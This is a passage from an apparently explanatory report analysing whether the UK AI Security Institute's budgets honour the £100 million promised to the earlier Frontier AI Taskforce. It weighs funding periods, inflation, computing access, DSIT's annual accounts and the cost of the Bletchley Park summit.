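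The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, also wrote to the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that day. Her letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), described AISI as a "more permanent structure" and enclosed the policy paper. The letter itself does not mention funding or any condition attached to it.

The promise was therefore to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding, not to provide £100 million a year. DSIT did not state the 2024-25 amount, so it is impossible to tell whether £60 million a year honours the promise. In cash terms, it does if the 2024-25 amount was £60 million or less. If the £100 million covered only 2023-24 and 2024-25, that would require at least £40 million to have been for 2023-24.

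The £66 million that DSIT first allocated to AISI for 2025-26 could be the promised continuation. In that case, the taskforce would have had £66 million for 2024-25 and, if the £100 million covered two years, £34 million for 2023-24. This is a guess, though it would fit the taskforce's slow start. If it is right, AISI's budget fell below the promised level in 2026-27.

Even then, the government might not have broken its promise, because the promise was conditional. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government also made it before losing power in July 2024, and the Labour government that set AISI's budgets from 2025-26 was free to make its own decision.

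### Three comparisons

The table shows three ways to compare AISI's research budgets with the £100 million. The third adds the £69.0 million for 2025-26 to the £240 million planned for the following four years.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year against the whole sum | 69.0 ÷ 100 and 60 ÷ 100 | 69 per cent in 2025-26, 60 per cent in 2026-27 | The £100 million was for one year |
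| One year against £50 million | 69.0 ÷ 50 and 60 ÷ 50 | 138 per cent in 2025-26, 120 per cent in 2026-27 | The £100 million covered two years equally |
| Five years against the whole sum | (69.0 + 240) ÷ 100 | 309 per cent | Totals for periods of different lengths are comparable |

If the whole £100 million was for a single year, the institute's funding is 31 per cent lower in 2025-26 and 40 per cent lower in 2026-27. This is the weakest of the three comparisons, because the reference to 2024-25 funding makes that assumption unlikely.

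If the Taskforce's £100 million is split equally into £50 million a year, AISI's budget was 38 per cent above that level in one year and 20 per cent above it in the next. This comparison uses a more plausible period, but the result depends heavily on the equal split. If the Taskforce had £66 million for 2024-25, the budget rose slightly the next year and then fell below the 2024-25 level.

Inflation also reduces the apparent growth. At 2 per cent a year, £50 million in 2024-25 would be equivalent to £52.0 million in 2026-27, so AISI's £60 million would be about 15 per cent higher in real terms, rather than 20 per cent. In 2029-30, £60 million would be about 9 per cent higher.

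The five-year total makes AISI's funding look three times as large as the taskforce's, but most of that comes from counting more years. If the £100 million covered two years, the result breaks down like this:

- Length of the period: 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5
- Average per year: 61.8 ÷ 50 = 1.236
- Combined: 2.5 × 1.236 = 3.09

The yearly average therefore rises by about 24 per cent. The five-year total shows how much the government plans to spend on AISI, but not whether the institute is better funded than the taskforce was. It also excludes the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026. If all of that were for research and arrived by 2029-30, the total would be £429 million.

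### Why the comparisons are not like for like

Even with the right years, these calculations would compare an announced sum, the £100 million, with AISI's budgets. An announced sum can include money from several departments, and it is unclear whether the £20.25 million that other departments gave the taskforce in 2023-24 was part of the £100 million or came on top of it. If it was part of the total, DSIT and any later contributors had to provide only £79.75 million; otherwise, the taskforce had more than £100 million.

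The figures also cover different types of spending. The government did not limit the £100 million to research, and buying AI for public services might not have counted as research. AISI's figures leave out any resource budget, but the omitted amount may be small, since DSIT said in the policy paper that AISI's funding would be part of the government's investment in research and development.

Both the £100 million and AISI's research budget understate the value of the computing available for safety work. The taskforce's money came on top of about £900 million for a new supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. The government later promised AISI priority access to the resource, which it valued at £300 million. AISI may still buy some computing from its own budget, but it doesn't have to pay to build these machines.

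This arrangement probably helps AISI more than it helped the taskforce. In December 2023 the network's Cambridge computer was still a few weeks from opening, and the much larger Isambard-AI in Bristol did not launch until July 2025, according to DSIT. AISI could therefore have more computing power than the taskforce had, even on the same budget.

Differences in remit, type of spending and computing all tend to make AISI look worse funded relative to the taskforce than it is. Inflation makes it look better funded than it is. There is no sound way to combine these effects into one corrected figure without knowing how much of the £100 million was for safety.

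### What the taskforce and AISI actually spent

Actual spending would be a better basis for comparison than announcements and budgets, but DSIT's annual reports help little because the audited accounts compare spending with the Estimate, which groups the taskforce and AISI with many other activities on a single line.

DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) shows £226.7 million of spending on that line, "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", with the regulators Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office listed separately. The total is more than twice the £100 million announced for the taskforce, so it gives almost no indication of how much of that money the team spent in its first year.

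The report's explanation of underspending is slightly more useful. DSIT spent £244.5 million less capital than its final budget allowed, and attributed £236.1 million of this to three causes:

- £121.4 million for the Met Office's supercomputer
- £67.3 million for a programme called the Diversification Strategy
- £47.4 million for a scheme that guaranteed funding to British researchers while the UK was outside the EU's Horizon programme

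This leaves a net £8.4 million for everything else in the department. The taskforce is therefore unlikely to have fallen far short of its final capital budget, unless overspending elsewhere hid the gap. But DSIT had already cut that budget by the £10 million it gave up, and the report's financial review doesn't include the amount left. The taskforce could have spent almost all of its final budget and still used much less than half of the £100 million.

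The figure for 2024-25 would be the most useful, because the government promised to continue that year's funding. The permanent secretary's statement in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025) mentions AISI's change of name but not how much AISI cost. DSIT's later table of research spending shows zero for AISI, which doesn't establish the figure either.

For 2025-26, the permanent secretary reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models and secured access agreements with the main developers. The statement does not give the cost of this work, and the £69.0 million is only a budget.

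### The cost of the AI Safety Summit

Some of the taskforce's money might have gone towards the AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the summit's cost to the department at £27.7 million in 2023-24. DSIT did not say which budget paid for it.

The taskforce and the summit were closely connected, but they did not necessarily share a budget. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board to bring the two efforts together, and the taskforce's researchers demonstrated their tests of AI models at the summit. However, the government's September statement described them separately, and much of the cost of hosting an international meeting would not normally count as research.

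If the summit's cost came out of the £100 million, £72.3 million was left for the taskforce's other work, or an average of £36.2 million a year over two years. AISI's £60 million would then be 66 per cent higher than the taskforce's average, rather than 20 per cent. If the money came from another budget, the 20 per cent figure stands. In either case, the summit's cost would probably not affect a comparison with the taskforce's 2024-25 funding alone, because DSIT recorded that cost in the previous year.
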